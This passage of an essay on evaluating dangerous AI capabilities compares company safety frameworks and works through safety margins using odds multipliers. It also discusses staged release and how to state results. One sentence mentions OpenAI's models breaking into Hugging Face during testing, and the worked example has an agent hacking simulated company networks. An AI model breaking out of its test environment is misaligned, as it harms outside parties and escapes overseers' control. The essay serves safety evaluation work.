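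The current version of the policy, 3.4, took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on 2 December. It has no general rule on elicitation and no margin. Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, but says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy does closely describe one kind of attacker for new chemical and biological weapons, a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading programmes.

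Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI aims to measure the full extent of a model's capabilities, including those the attackers in its threat models could elicit. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company regards "any one-time capability elicitation" as a lower bound. That principle does not set a margin. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August.

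The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses alert thresholds intended to warn before a model reaches a critical capability level. A threshold works as a margin if it is far enough below the critical level to allow for progress between tests.

Companies that sign the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are asked to use state-of-the-art elicitation, match the realistic abilities of people who might misuse the model, and include a safety margin for the limits of their assessment. They choose the size of the margin themselves. METR's (2025) sample company framework, which is based on the Code, requires "state-of-the-art elicitation techniques" so that evaluators don't underestimate a model. OpenAI (2026) has published a document explaining how its practices fit the Code and a similar Californian law.

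These promises are hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, and it judged what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but it would be hard to prove that a model was not "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

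### Working out a margin

Evaluators can make a margin less arbitrary by estimating how much each change from sandbox to deployment would help the agent. In an illustrative example, an agent succeeds in 5% of sandbox runs, and the evaluators expect a larger budget, better tools and more attempts to raise its odds of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, here 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying the odds by each estimated gain, instead of multiplying the percentage, keeps the resulting chance of success below 100%.

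| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for a larger budget | 1.5 | 3 |
| Multiplier for better tools | 1.2 | 4 |
| Multiplier for more attempts | 1 | 2 |
| All three multiplied | 1.8 | 24 |
| Odds of success in deployment | 0.095 | 1.26 |
| Success rate in deployment | 9% | 56% |

The range is wide even though none of the multipliers is extreme. It is wider if the 5% came from 5 successes in 100 runs, because the true sandbox rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. Taking the extremes of both ranges gives a deployment rate between 3% and 75%.

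A developer can also work backwards from the risk it will accept. For the high estimate to stay below 10%, the success rate in the sandbox would have to be below about 0.5%. Evaluators would need roughly 650 runs without a success to show this with 95% confidence. At $10 a run, that would cost $6,500, which is a small price for a company about to release a major model.

But the calculation, like the military's handbook multipliers, assumes that each change helps by the same factor whatever else has changed. If better tools and a larger budget remove the same obstacle, their combined multiplier might be 4 instead of 12, which would lower the high estimate from 56% to 30%. If the tools are especially useful in long runs, the combined multiplier might be 36, which would raise the estimate to 79%.

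The multiplier for attempts also depends on the target. Doubling the odds is about right for a second independent attempt, but ten attempts would multiply the odds by about 13. No multiplier accounts for a route that was closed in the sandbox. If web access opens a separate route that works 40% of the time, even the low estimate rises from 9% to 45%.

Evaluators should therefore measure the multipliers on the model they are testing, and test combinations where they can. A margin based on these measurements protects against known changes of roughly known size. For a closed route, evaluators need either to test the model with the route open or to have safeguards that would be adequate if the route worked.

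### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can avoid some extrapolation by first giving a model to a small group, watching what happens and then widening access. The first users bring their own tools, problems and budgets, so they may discover abilities that the evaluators missed. The developer can also withdraw a hosted model or tighten its safeguards. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

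If a developer detects no harm in the first stage of a release, that is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose trial users make 100,000 requests that could lead to harm, and the developer detects no harmful successes. If its monitoring detects every harmful success, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful success is 0.003% per request. If it detects only one in ten, the bound is 0.03%, which would allow 30,000 harmful successes in 100 million such requests after general release. The trial users are also likely to be people the developer trusts, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what criminals would do. Developers can partly correct for this by paying some trial users to attack the safeguards.

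Staged release works best when harm is visible, limited and reversible. Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would remove the feedback that let older industries learn from accidents. For example, if the first serious misuse of a model starts a pandemic, the developer can't use what it learned to make the next stage of the release safer.

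Publishing a model's weights also ends a staged release, because the developer can't recall copies or monitor how people use them. The developer can still add a stage beforehand by hosting the model for a trial group and letting them fine-tune it. The margin for an open-weight release also has to cover later improvements in scaffolds and training. Theft of the weights could have the same result as publishing them. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, before the first stage of a release would have begun. Developers therefore need some estimate of a model's dangerous capabilities before they deploy it, even internally.

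### Stating the result

Evaluators should state which conditions a result depends on. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) said the company "cannot rule out" critical capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. This accurately described incomplete evidence and let OpenAI warn people before it had proof. By September OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, provided it had "the right tools and access". That phrase makes clear that the capability depends on the model's resources as well as the model itself, though readers would also need to know which tools and what access.

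The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) expresses likelihoods in words, from "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely", and lists limitations such as the possibility that models have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes. Even rough numbers would be easier to check later.

For the agent in the margin example, a good statement might read as follows.

> The agent took control of 5 of 100 different simulated company networks, with one run on each. It had 50 million tokens per run, a standard set of hacking tools, no internet access and no defenders to evade. From this result, the evaluators infer that an attacker with a larger budget, better tools and a second attempt would succeed against between 3% and 75% of similar undefended networks. This range combines sampling error with estimated multipliers, and it rests on the untested assumption that the multipliers do not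 interact. The estimate does not cover web access, deception of employees, help from a human expert, further training or defended networks, because the evaluators did not test them. Two engineers spent four weeks improving the scaffold on practice tasks, and the success rate was still rising at 50 million tokens. The evaluators will repeat the test within six months, or sooner if a much better scaffold becomes public.

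If the agent had failed all 100 runs, evaluators should state in the first paragraph that it did not succeed under these conditions, not that it cannot attack company networks. They should then start the inference from the 95% upper bound of 3%, which rises to 42% with the high multipliers.
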